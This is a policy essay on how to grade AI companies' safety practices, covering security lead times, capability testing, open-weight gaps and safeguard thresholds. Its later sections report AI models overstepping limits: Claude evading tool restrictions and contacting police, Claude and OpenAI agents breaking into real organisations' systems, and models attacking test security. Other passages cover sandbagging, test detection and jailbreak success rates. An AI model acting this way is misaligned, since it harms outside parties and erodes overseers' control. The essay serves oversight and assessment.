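The case for an absolute standard is partly practical. The Future of Life Institute argues that competition may reward profit over safety, and that its Index can counteract this by making companies' practices visible and comparable, which puts their reputations at stake. This pressure works only if readers can compare companies and trust the comparison, which is easier when every company faces the same criteria. Under a risk-relative standard, two companies with identical practices can get different grades, and the one with the lower grade may find it easier to dispute the risk estimate than to improve its practices.

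That is a real weakness of risk-relative grading, but common criteria are easy to check only when the practice is visible.

 

A list of the criteria that are easiest to compare can omit some of the most important safeguards, such as security. A commenter on *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) thought that Google protected its systems better than OpenAI and Anthropic did. Stein-Perlman had the same impression but found it hard to capture the quality of a company's security with objective criteria based on public information.

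Another argument is that frontier AI may pose risks as severe as those of nuclear power or aviation, so AI companies should meet similar standards. Stelling and colleagues justify their demanding benchmark this way, saying that the public and others with a stake in AI may expect the same level of assurance that those industries provide.

But hazardous industries hold different sites to different standards, as the chlorine and methanol plants show, so copying those industries faithfully would mean varying the standard for AI developers too.

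The comparison is more useful as an argument for acting early. Stelling and colleagues point out that the older industries developed their safety practices gradually by learning from accidents. AI companies may not get that chance, because some of the possible harms are irreversible or global, capabilities can improve before adequate safeguards exist, and a model might hide its capabilities from testers. These are good reasons to set a standard before a disaster happens, but they don't show that the developer of a weak model needs the same safeguards as the developer of a dangerous one.

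### Practices that take years to build

The best argument against judging companies only by their current risk concerns lead times:

1. Protecting a model's weights from a hostile state takes years of preparation.
2. A developer may get less warning than that before its models become dangerous enough to need the protection.
3. Therefore, the developer has to start before its models are dangerous.

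The evidence that preparation takes years is fairly good. In a 2024 study of how to protect model weights, RAND, an American research organisation, warned that if AI advanced rapidly, sufficient security would require investment "starting today" and well beyond what companies seemed likely to spend. The necessary measures could take five years, according to SecurityWeek's account of the study. They include completely isolated networks and hardware that decrypts the weights only for processing and never releases them.

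RAND's highest level of protection, Security Level 5 (SL5), could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, a budget of up to $1 billion and years to work. The draft standard would put the models on a network with no outside connections, inside buildings that block radio signals. It would also physically limit how fast data could leave the system, even after a successful break-in.

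Much of the delay comes from things that a company can't buy at short notice. AI chips would have to protect the weights even from someone who controlled the host computer, and current commercial chips fall short of this. Chip makers need years to develop such features, so developers have to request them while the chip is still being designed. Developers also need time to construct buildings and vet staff. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

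AI Lab Watch's blog gives a shorter estimate, saying that finishing the process in less than a couple of years would probably be prohibitively expensive. Even on this estimate, a developer needs about two years' notice. The estimate is based on conversations with security specialists rather than a detailed study. According to the blog, AI will probably speed up some security work, and it suggests that companies start with the parts AI won't help much with, for which construction is an obvious candidate.

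Recent experience suggests that a standard that rises with risk may not rise in time. In June 2025, AI Lab Watch judged that strong security wasn't necessary yet and that OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities sounded very high. OpenAI had not yet defined the security standard for that threshold. Fourteen months later, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that its next model had reached it.

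Companies' claims about biological risk changed even faster. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, noted that within three months Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all gone from denying that their models had dangerous capabilities to saying that their best ones might help extremists make biological weapons. The AI Safety Index comes out twice a year, so such a change can happen entirely between two editions. Stein-Perlman had already argued that the companies' tests didn't support their earlier denials, so some models may have become dangerous before anyone admitted it, in which case the companies would have had even less warning than the dates suggest.

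Early security has drawbacks too. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that the main one is slowing people down, and that even routine measures such as company phones annoy employees. A developer that adopted SL5 alone would fall behind its rivals, so AI Lab Watch thinks strong security requires coordination. But Brundage also observes that people aren't great at planning for the long term. If that is true of AI companies, they will tend to start security work too late without outside pressure, some of which a scorecard could supply.

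This shows that a developer should start work on a safeguard once the danger could plausibly arrive within the time the safeguard takes to build, but not that every developer should meet the same standard. Suppose SL5 takes five years to reach. A company that might train a model worth protecting at that level in three years is already two years late, while one that couldn't do so for ten years can wait another five. The first company can still wait two and a half years before starting on a filter that takes six months to build.

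The lead-time argument therefore supports a risk-relative standard that counts future risk. A company graded only on its current models would get full marks until it was too late to prepare for riskier ones. Since forecasts of AI progress are unreliable, a grader should also add a margin to the lead time, especially for a company that could catch up quickly by building on someone else's open-weight model.

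### The AI Lab Watch exchange

The same problem came up on a smaller scale in a forum discussion when AI Lab Watch launched in April 2024. The scorecard's deployment criteria mostly gave companies credit for safeguards they already had. One commenter objected that these criteria seemed to penalise companies for publishing their models' weights, which wasn't clearly bad at the time.

Another commenter, who had given feedback on the project before the launch, at first disagreed but changed their mind after rereading the criteria. The first criterion allowed a company to publish weights if it had said what risk-assessment result would make it stop. But other criteria required measures such as checking customers' identities, which a developer can't impose on people who run their own copies of a model. The commenter also thought that some of the measures weren't worthwhile for the low-risk models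 of the day, and proposed giving credit to a company with a credible plan to add the safeguards once its models became powerful.

Stein-Perlman largely agreed, though the change wouldn't have affected any company's score at the time. Under a suggested new wording, a company could get credit for checking identities, or for showing that it was prepared to, if it had set a threshold for starting and the threshold wasn't too high. Without that condition, a company could promise any safeguard at a level of danger it never expected to reach. Stein-Perlman also conceded that the deployment criteria mostly didn't work well for companies behind the frontier, which might reasonably not have prepared yet.

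In the next reply, security was a firm exception. A company should have to show that its weights are actually secure, and showing only that it could secure them would not be fully convincing. A server that withstood attacks by well-funded professional hackers would be reasonably good evidence, but only for part of what a company needs.

There are good reasons to treat security differently from misuse filters. Once a developer releases a filtered model, outsiders can attack the filter and publish what they find, so a broken promise soon becomes obvious. They can't inspect a company's defences against spies in the same way. Security failures are also harder to fix, because a developer can quickly tighten a weak filter but can't get stolen weights back.

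Companies' record on keeping promises also supports the exception. AI Lab Watch reports that Anthropic added an exception for some insiders to its security standard at the last minute, presumably because it had to meet the standard and couldn't meet the old version. Axios reported in July 2026 that AI companies were retreating from their safety pledges. Stelling and colleagues write that when a company puts off specifying its safeguards, outsiders can't assess them until the risk has arrived.

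The 2025 version of the scorecard gave preparation a bigger role. Stein-Perlman now asked companies to "prepare to prevent catastrophic misuse" once their models could enable it. Under the security criterion, companies should prepare to protect their weights from the most capable attackers by the time AI massively speeds up research. The best scores were still only 14% for preventing misuse and 5% for security, so a grader can give credit for preparation and be strict about what counts.

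For security, scorers could count progress that is hard to fake. A half-finished secure building or a signed agreement with a chip maker is much better evidence than a paragraph in a policy. A developer that says it could move to SL5 within six months could also rehearse part of the move in front of outside testers.

### Which practices can wait

METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for developers whose models are not yet at the frontier, divides practices by when they begin. Some apply immediately, including tests before each deployment. More intensive tests and stronger safeguards follow once the developer no longer meets certain conditions. Practices with long lead times need a start date of their own, somewhere between the two. Eight common practices could be sorted like this:

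| Practice | When to start | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Immediately | Nobody knows which safeguards a model needs until someone tests it |
| Honest reporting of test results and incidents | Immediately | It costs little, and graders can't estimate risk without it |
| A named person who can stop a release, and a safe way for staff to object | Immediately | Someone has to act on bad results, and even a small company can afford this |
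| Security against hostile states | Years before the threshold | Buildings, chips and vetted staff take roughly two to five years |
| Methods for controlling a model that works against its developer | Years before the threshold | Researchers still have to invent many of them |
| Checking customers' identities | At the threshold | It prevents little harm on a weak model, and a developer can start before granting access |
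| Filters for dangerous requests | At the threshold | A weak model has little dangerous help to give |
| Keeping the weights private | At the threshold | Publishing a weak model does little harm and lets others study and adapt it |

"At the threshold" means before anyone outside the company can use the dangerous model. A developer that waits until then to write its first filter will probably release a bad one or delay the launch, so it should build and test one earlier, even if it keeps the filter switched off.

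Several of these practices also come in stronger and weaker forms. Every company should require two-factor authentication, which costs almost nothing, but few need a building that blocks radio signals. Governance can also scale with risk, as it does at NVIDIA.

Methods for controlling models are the hardest to assign to either standard, because nobody knows how long they will take to develop. Painter says it might not yet be technically possible for a company to show that it could control a highly capable model. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks offer only open research directions on the risk of losing control of a model. The companies closest to building such models should be researching control methods now. A company several years behind can reasonably wait and use the leaders' methods, provided the leaders publish them.

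Open-weight developers can't wait as long to put safeguards in place, because they can't add a filter to copies that people have already downloaded. Before each release, they also have to test for dangers that might appear only after other people have trained the model further.

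## Estimating the risk a developer's systems pose

To decide which safeguards a developer needs now and which can wait, an assessor has to estimate how dangerous its models are. The estimate depends on what the models can do, who can use them and what they can access. It also depends on whether the assessor counts all the risk the models pose or only what they add to the risk from other companies' models.

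### What capability tests measure

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three main ways that the forum's member AI companies test for dangerous capabilities. The first, which takes the fewest resources, is to run a new model through standard question sets and compare its scores with those of a previously assessed model. The second, a bottleneck test, tests for one ability that experts think most attackers lack. For example, if novices usually fail to make biological weapons because they lack laboratory skills, testers check whether the model can guide a novice through laboratory work. The third, a threat simulation, is a human uplift trial that measures how much the model helps people through a long stretch of a realistic attack.

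The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured uplift on one part of such an attack, writing a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that non-experts using leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. The true figure could plausibly be between 2.8 and 7.9. In terms of probability, if 10% of the internet-only group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 34% of the AI group did.

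Someone with a workable protocol would still have to obtain the materials, carry out the work and spread the result, and could fail at any of these steps. If writing the protocol were the only obstacle, the model in this example would raise the chance of a successful attack from 10% to 34%. If three more steps were needed, each with a 10% chance of success, the model would raise the chance from 1 in 10,000 to about 3.4 in 10,000. An assessor therefore needs both an uplift figure and a threat model, which is a step-by-step account of how the harm would happen. The threat model should also cover the other steps that AI could make easier. AISI found, for example, that the best systems were up to 90% better than human experts at helping people fix failed experiments.

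AISI's report covers models released up to October 2025, and the evidence on newer models' biological abilities is less direct. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make weapons. In 2026, Anthropic went further and judged that Fable 5 could help a weapon maker. But there are no uplift trials on the flagship models in the summer 2026 AI Safety Index, so an assessor has to extrapolate from older trials and the companies' own judgments.

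Cyber capability is easier to measure because a model can attack a simulated network without hurting anyone. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, describes tests on 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. Taking over one network requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Two models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since AISI began testing in 2023. OpenAI's Astra, which followed a few months later, broke out of a hardened web browser. The simulated networks have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so these results may overstate what a model could do to a well-protected company.

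Records of real misuse are a useful check on the tests. Anthropic (2026) examined cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and tried to judge how much AI had increased the speed, scale and depth of each attack. But a company can only study the misuse it detects, so these records probably leave out the most careful attackers.

### Tests with and without safeguards

A model that gives no dangerous answers may be unable to give them, or it may be refusing. The difference matters because people can undo a refusal by tricking the model, training it further or stealing its weights.

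In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) showed this with four models that are now old. They measured the models' knowledge of dangerous chemistry using questions mild enough not to trigger refusals, then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make.

OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75% on the knowledge questions, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, while o1 complied with fewer than 15%. An assessor who saw only the knowledge scores would rate the two models alike. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15% of the requests, but it scored only 45% for knowledge. If the assessor saw only the refusals, o1 would get the same rating as Gemini, even though o1 could do more harm if somebody stole its weights.

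An assessor can estimate inherent risk from tests without safeguards and residual risk from tests with them. When Bowen and colleagues compared companies' publications, few companies had reported both. OpenAI had done so for o1, but Anthropic gave results only without safeguards, Google gave them only with safeguards, and DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluation of its R1 model.

The two kinds of test should give similar results for an open-weight model, because its safeguards are easy to remove. DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's cyber tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

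### Comparing a new model with older ones

Threat simulations are too slow and expensive to run on every model, so assessors will often have to rely on comparisons. The Frontier Model Forum describes two ways a comparison can show that a model's risk is acceptable. The new model may be less capable in every area than one that was safe without safeguards. Or it may be about as capable as a model that safeguards have made safe, provided the developer gives it the same safeguards. An open-weight developer can't rely on safeguards in this way.

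A fair comparison requires similar prompts for both models and questions that neither saw in training. The test also has to be hard enough that neither model gets nearly everything right. If one scores 98% and the other 99%, the second could still be far better at the hardest tasks. Two models can also perform equally well on general science while one is much better at virology, so testers should include some questions from each dangerous field.

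When a comparison leaves doubt, the Frontier Model Forum suggests a bottleneck test, followed by a threat simulation if the model passes it. This order also makes sense for outside assessors because it reserves the expensive work for models that might be dangerous.

### Who can use the model, and what it can reach

Exposure differs most between open and closed weights because, as AISI points out, a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses control of it. Price also affects who can misuse a model. AISI spent about $85 on one long attempt to attack a simulated network with Anthropic's Opus models, and estimated that an attempt with DeepSeek's V4-Pro would cost $1.19. V4-Pro was the weaker attacker, but someone with $85 could run it about 70 times.

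The number of users is most useful for estimating the risk of accidents. Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of ten million. With a million conversations a week, this would happen about once every ten weeks, and with a billion, about 100 times a week. User numbers are a poor guide to the risk of deliberate misuse, because a single capable attacker could do most of the damage.

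Outsiders have trouble counting the users of open-weight models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that open models accounted for about a third of usage in late 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. That figure leaves out everyone who runs a downloaded copy on their own computer.

Tools and permissions matter because a model that can run commands, send email or move money can do harm by itself, while one that can only write text needs a person to act on what it writes. Tools also make a model more capable. AISI found that in late 2024 the best software built around models raised success rates on a programming test by almost 40%. An assessor should therefore test a model with the tools its users have, and ask what the developer lets it do without human approval.

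A company's own staff and automated systems use its models too, sometimes months before anyone else. This use adds to exposure even when a model has no customers.

### The Shanghai risk zones

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) considers capability and exposure together. It breaks each danger down into a deployment environment, a threat source and an enabling capability. For an automated cyberattack, the environment might be a computer with internet access, the threat source a criminal, and the enabling capability the skill to carry out an attack from start to finish. The same model in a chat window with no tools would pose less risk, because the criminal would have to carry out every step themselves.

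The laboratory then sets two lines for each danger. The red line marks an outcome it considers intolerable, and the yellow line is an early warning based on a concrete scenario that could lead to that outcome. Models below both lines are in the green zone, and developers can release them routinely and keep monitoring them. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. For a model in the red zone, the developer should suspend development, release or both until it has reduced the risk.

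In July 2025 the laboratory published results for 18 models. It found none in the red zone, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most were green for self-replication and deception, though some reasoning models were yellow. Most were yellow for persuasion. The laboratory could not rule out that most were yellow for biology and chemistry, and stating this uncertainty is more useful to an assessor than a green rating based on weak tests.

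The zones work less well for open-weight models, which made up 13 of the 18. The yellow zone calls for a controlled release, which isn't possible with open weights, so a developer needs good evidence that a model is green before publishing its weights.

Ratings also go out of date quickly. In an update, Liu and colleagues found that models available by the end of January 2026 solved easy and medium hacking challenges but consistently failed those that required long planning. Within three months, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made the jumps that AISI recorded. An assessor should put an expiry date of a few months on any cyber rating, and replace the rating sooner if the developer releases a stronger model.

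### Choosing a baseline

A model's absolute risk is the total risk it poses, and its marginal risk is the risk it adds relative to a baseline. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) list several possible baselines, including human performance, the models available at some earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. They think measuring marginal risk is generally sensible, partly because catastrophes are too rare for anyone to estimate their absolute probability well.

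They are concerned about the use of competitors as the baseline. By October 2025, 13 organisations had published safety frameworks, and at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred to risk relative to competitors. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. Such a provision could let a company weaken its safeguards when a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker ones. OpenAI would first have to announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the overall risk of severe harm would not rise meaningfully.

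One reasonable argument for this is that strict filters on a company's model inconvenience its customers and protect almost nobody if criminals can already get the same help from a rival's model. But the company would need to know how capable the rival's model is and how good its safeguards are, and rivals keep much of this information private. The company also has an incentive to overestimate how much the rival's model helps criminals. Williams and colleagues observe that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to accept weaker safety measures by pointing out that a competitor had caused more deaths.

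Even an accurate comparison doesn't guarantee that the total risk stays the same. A criminal may not know about the rival's model, may find it hard to switch, or may do more harm with two models than with either alone. The argument fails almost completely for accidents, as it did for the sixth chlorine plant.

Small increases can also add up to a large risk. Suppose companies take turns releasing models, and an assessor ignores any release that adds no more than 10% to the risk from the riskiest model already available. If that model causes 10 expected deaths a year and each new one adds the full 10%, the eighth release will cause about 21 and the twenty-fifth about 108. Each company could truthfully say it had raised the risk by only 10%. Williams and colleagues call this gradual build-up a "boiling frog" dynamic.

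If the assessor measured every model against the same earlier date, they would see by the eighth release that the risk had doubled. But a fixed date wouldn't help with risks that grow with the number of models. In an example from the brief, one risky model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, and a second could double the total. If ten companies each had such a model and the chances were independent, the total would be almost 10%, though no company had added more than one percentage point.

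The brief borrows a legal analogy in which a worker has jobs at five asbestos mines and exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each owner can argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, yet some courts would hold every owner liable. An assessor scoring safety could sensibly take the same approach and estimate absolute risk for accidents and loss of control. The assessor would give credit for low marginal risk only for misuse, and only where attackers can easily get the same help elsewhere.

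### How far open-weight models trail

For misuse, the most important baseline is the models people can already download. The best current estimate is that open-weight models trail the leading closed models by about six months on cyber capability. In the newest figure, from October 2026, the research group Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cyber index, 6–7 months behind.

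AISI got a similar result in July with the previous version, GLM-5.2. The model was four months behind on short cyber tasks and almost seven on attacks against whole networks. AISI had measured a gap of 6–10 months through most of 2025. On a broader index of ability, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, gives a larger gap when test questions are private.

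| Estimate | What it covers | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 |

The larger gap on private benchmarks suggests that public ones overstate open models' abilities, perhaps because the questions leak into their training data. But AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to maximize their performance. It also warns against applying its cyber results to other abilities, so an assessor shouldn't assume the gap is also six months in biology.

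When the leading models are improving fast, a model only months behind them can be much less capable. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the best cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

These figures affect the scores of both closed and open-weight developers. A company that builds a dangerous closed model should expect something similar to be available without safeguards within a year, which makes its early warnings to defenders more valuable. The assessor should compare an open-weight model with the best model that people could already download, rather than with the leading closed models. GLM-5.2 did about as well on AISI's short tasks as Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier, but it could still add risk because Anthropic could monitor and ban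 people who misused Opus 4.6.

There may also be less official evidence on open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the US government's voluntary framework reviews some closed models for cyber risk but doesn't yet cover open ones.

### Why estimates come out too low

Testers often do a poor job of drawing out a model's full ability, which is called elicitation. They may give the model too little time, poor tools or clumsy instructions. Users will have months to find better methods, and they can also train an open-weight model further. AISI acknowledges that its results may generally underestimate the limits of models' abilities, even though it has more experience than most testers. An assessor should treat a test result as a minimum estimate of a model's ability, especially if the model was still improving when its time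 or computing budget ran out.

Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a developer might miss a dangerous ability before release. The worst case is a model that deliberately does badly to hide what it can do. AISI found that models could sometimes do this when told to, but up to October 2025 it had no evidence of them doing it unprompted. An assessor can check for this by comparing a model's results on dangerous-capability tests with its performance in ordinary work. If a model writes excellent software for customers but fails simple hacking exercises, the assessor should trust the exercise results less.

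Another common error is to read missing tests as low risk. Bowen and colleagues quote Meta's statement that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" in what malicious users could do with Llama 3.1. Without details of the tests, an assessor can't tell whether Meta tested thoroughly and found nothing or barely tested at all. Mistral published no tests of Large 3, so assessors had even less evidence about that model.

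Assessors also tend to leave out models that the public can't use, as the AI Safety Index's risk-assessment sheet largely did with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Events in 2026 showed that a model can hurt people even if it has no customers.

### Risk before release

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) lists four kinds of potentially harmful action that Claude took during tests and internal work, with no customer involved. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Some cases involved US government websites.

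In one case Claude Haiku 4.5 told a police department that it might have information about a homicide and had seen someone who matched the description, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Haiku 4.5 was already on sale, so the danger came from testing and internal use generally, and the company's unreleased models go through the same testing.

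Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

More serious incidents had come to light earlier. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. As is normal in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards included in the released versions. One incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Opus 4.6, which was released the next month. Another of the models was for internal research, according to Axios' *Anthropic's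 models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

The models' belief that they were in a simulation doesn't fully explain what they did. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 still attacked them, though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. In the company's favour, the models kept to their assigned exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and never tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where Claude isn't instructed to carry out a cyberattack.

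The investigation also shows that an incident count depends on which transcripts are searched. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts it had missed, from tests with internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Someone who scored the company in July would have counted three incidents, and a company that never searched would have reported none.

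An assessor should ask each developer about its most capable internal model, what that model can reach, and who reviews its logs. Some companies already publish part of this information. Anthropic (2025) argued in a pilot report that its summer 2025 models posed no significant risk of contributing to a catastrophe through their own actions. The report left out deliberate misuse by people, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in the conclusion, but publishing the argument allowed outsiders to check it.

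### Scoring missing evidence

A fair way to handle missing evidence is to assign the developer the highest level of risk that the available evidence leaves plausible, then lower it when better evidence arrives. Counting missing evidence as low risk would let a developer improve its score by not testing, while always counting it as the highest risk would give a student project the same rating as Mythos 5.

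Outsiders can run general benchmarks on almost any model they can use, so an assessor can compare a model that hasn't been tested for risk with one of similar ability that has. The assessor uses the tested model's results until the developer supplies its own.

| Evidence about a dangerous capability | Estimate to use |
|---|---|
| Thorough tests found little ability | The measured level, plus a margin for weak elicitation |
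| Tests could not rule the ability out | Assume the model has it |
| No tests, but the model is clearly weaker than one found safe without safeguards | The safe model's level |
| No tests, and the model is about as capable as a dangerous one | The dangerous model's level |
| No tests and no good comparison | The highest level found in models of similar size and date |
| The developer tested but withheld the results | The same as if it had not tested |

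Several companies assumed in 2025 that their own models had abilities they couldn't rule out, and added safeguards against biological misuse. Under the rule for weaker models, Mistral can have the low estimate without paying for an uplift trial if Large 3 does clearly worse than a model that testers have found harmless. The comparison would cover general science and programming, plus a few questions from each dangerous field.

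The assessor should treat exposure the same way. If a developer won't disclose what its internal models can do, the assessor should assume they are already as capable as its next release is likely to be. If it won't describe those models' permissions, the assessor should assume they can reach the internet. A developer can have good reasons to refuse some of these questions, since a detailed account of its internal systems would help attackers. In that case, it could show the details to an outside auditor in private and publish only the auditor's conclusion.

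The score should include the quality of the evidence alongside the risk estimate. If thorough tests support a high estimate, the developer needs strong safeguards. If the estimate is high because tests are missing, the developer should start by running them, and the estimate may then fall.

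## Working out which safeguards a level of risk requires

An assessor who knows how much risk a model poses still has to decide which safeguards that risk requires. If the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, for example, the assessor has to decide how strong its filters should be and which kinds of attackers the developer must prevent from stealing its weights. AI companies have already set such requirements for their own models, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States have set rougher ones for whole groups of companies. An assessor can borrow a lot from both, but would be unwise to copy either.

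### The same danger in three policies

The if-then commitments in frontier safety frameworks already tie the required safeguards to the level of risk. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a threshold for models that could help people with limited expertise or resources make biological weapons, so this threshold is a good one to compare.

Anthropic's threshold comes from version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect in July 2026. Anthropic still listed that version as current on 2 December. The other two thresholds come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

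| Company | What the model can do at the threshold | What has to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Robust filters, access controls, constant testing for ways around the filters, and protection of the weights |
| OpenAI | Give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Security controls during development, and misuse safeguards before release |
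| Google DeepMind | Help people with low to moderate resources enough to add harm on a severe scale | A safety case that the company's reviewers accept before general release, and security around the second of RAND's five levels |

The companies differ in how they use test results to make decisions. Google runs tests meant to trigger an alert before a model reaches the threshold. In August 2025, it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert level for such weapons, and it added safeguards without waiting to determine whether the model had also reached the threshold.

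In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its commitment to particular tests with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough below the threshold, partly because fixed tests can miss new dangers. At OpenAI, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders. In all three companies, the people who decide whether a model has crossed the threshold are also responsible for its commercial success.

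### How Astra got its safeguards

OpenAI's decisions about Astra are the best-documented case of a threshold leading to new safeguards. The company had defined "Critical" cyber ability in April 2025. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. If a model reached that level, OpenAI's framework required the company to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards good enough for a Critical model.

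On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and continued the work that did.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a broader slowdown. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold. Astra was one reason. Another was a separate incident in which OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cyber test. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, declared Astra Critical on 1 September and released it two days later.

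Whether OpenAI followed its own framework depends on when its duty to halt began. If it began on 7 August, any further training of Astra looks like a breach, unless the new controls count as the missing safeguards. If it began on 1 September, OpenAI had already specified the safeguards and did not have to stop. Either way, OpenAI took less than four weeks to decide which safeguards a Critical model needed, with a valuable product waiting, and then judged for itself that Astra had them. Outsiders had no earlier standard to check Astra against.

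The safeguards were substantial. OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and it refused 91.5% of the harmful cyber requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But a persistent attacker can try many jailbreaks. If each of 20 had an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one would get past the refusals about 83% of the time. An attacker's real chances should be lower because OpenAI has further layers behind the refusals, including classifiers and tighter limits on suspicious accounts. A useful requirement would set a maximum for how often an attacker can get through all the layers combined.

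OpenAI also had to guard against Astra attacking systems on its own initiative. It gave models very hard hacking exercises to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. In tests without safeguards, Sol tried to do so 56% of the time and Astra never did. As a second layer, automated monitors check Astra's reasoning and actions, using roughly 20% as much computing power as the work they monitor. But Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, which makes this safeguard less reliable for the model whose abilities require it.

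At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a long-term goal, but even partial ones would help an assessor if the company published them before next deciding whether to continue such a run.

### Anthropic's third version

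Anthropic's earlier policy resembled OpenAI's. It attached safeguards to levels of capability and committed the company to pausing if the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would take the lead. Version 3 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

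Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation for the industry at the biological threshold in the table above, but plans to do less than it recommends at the next one. That threshold covers a model that could replace the few specialists able to design a new weapon at least as deadly as COVID-19. Anthropic recommends that anyone with such a model make a strong argument that even well-funded teams couldn't exploit it, whether through jailbreaks or by stealing the weights. This would probably require security around the fourth of RAND's five levels, which is meant to stop most operations by leading states. Anthropic itself plans only to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more kinds of request, and to share what it learns about the threat with policymakers.

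This lets an assessor compare what a developer has publicly said a risk requires with what it actually plans to do, which is rarely possible. Under a risk-relative standard, the recommendation is a reasonable starting point for the requirement, and any gap between it and the company's practice is a shortfall. The assessor would have to apply the same requirement to every company with a comparable model. Otherwise Anthropic would lose marks that a rival could avoid by publishing no recommendations.

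Version 3 also introduced risk reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. They cover all its public models, and any internal models that pose significantly more misalignment or automated-research risk than those in earlier reports. Each report estimates the risk that remains after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. If the company decides to go ahead largely because rivals' models pose similar risks, the report must be approved by its board and by its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a say in who sits on the board.

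A report must have an outside review if the trust asks for one. It must also have one if it covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the risk for themselves. Reviewers see a nearly complete version, can't have a financial stake in Anthropic, and publish their disagreements.

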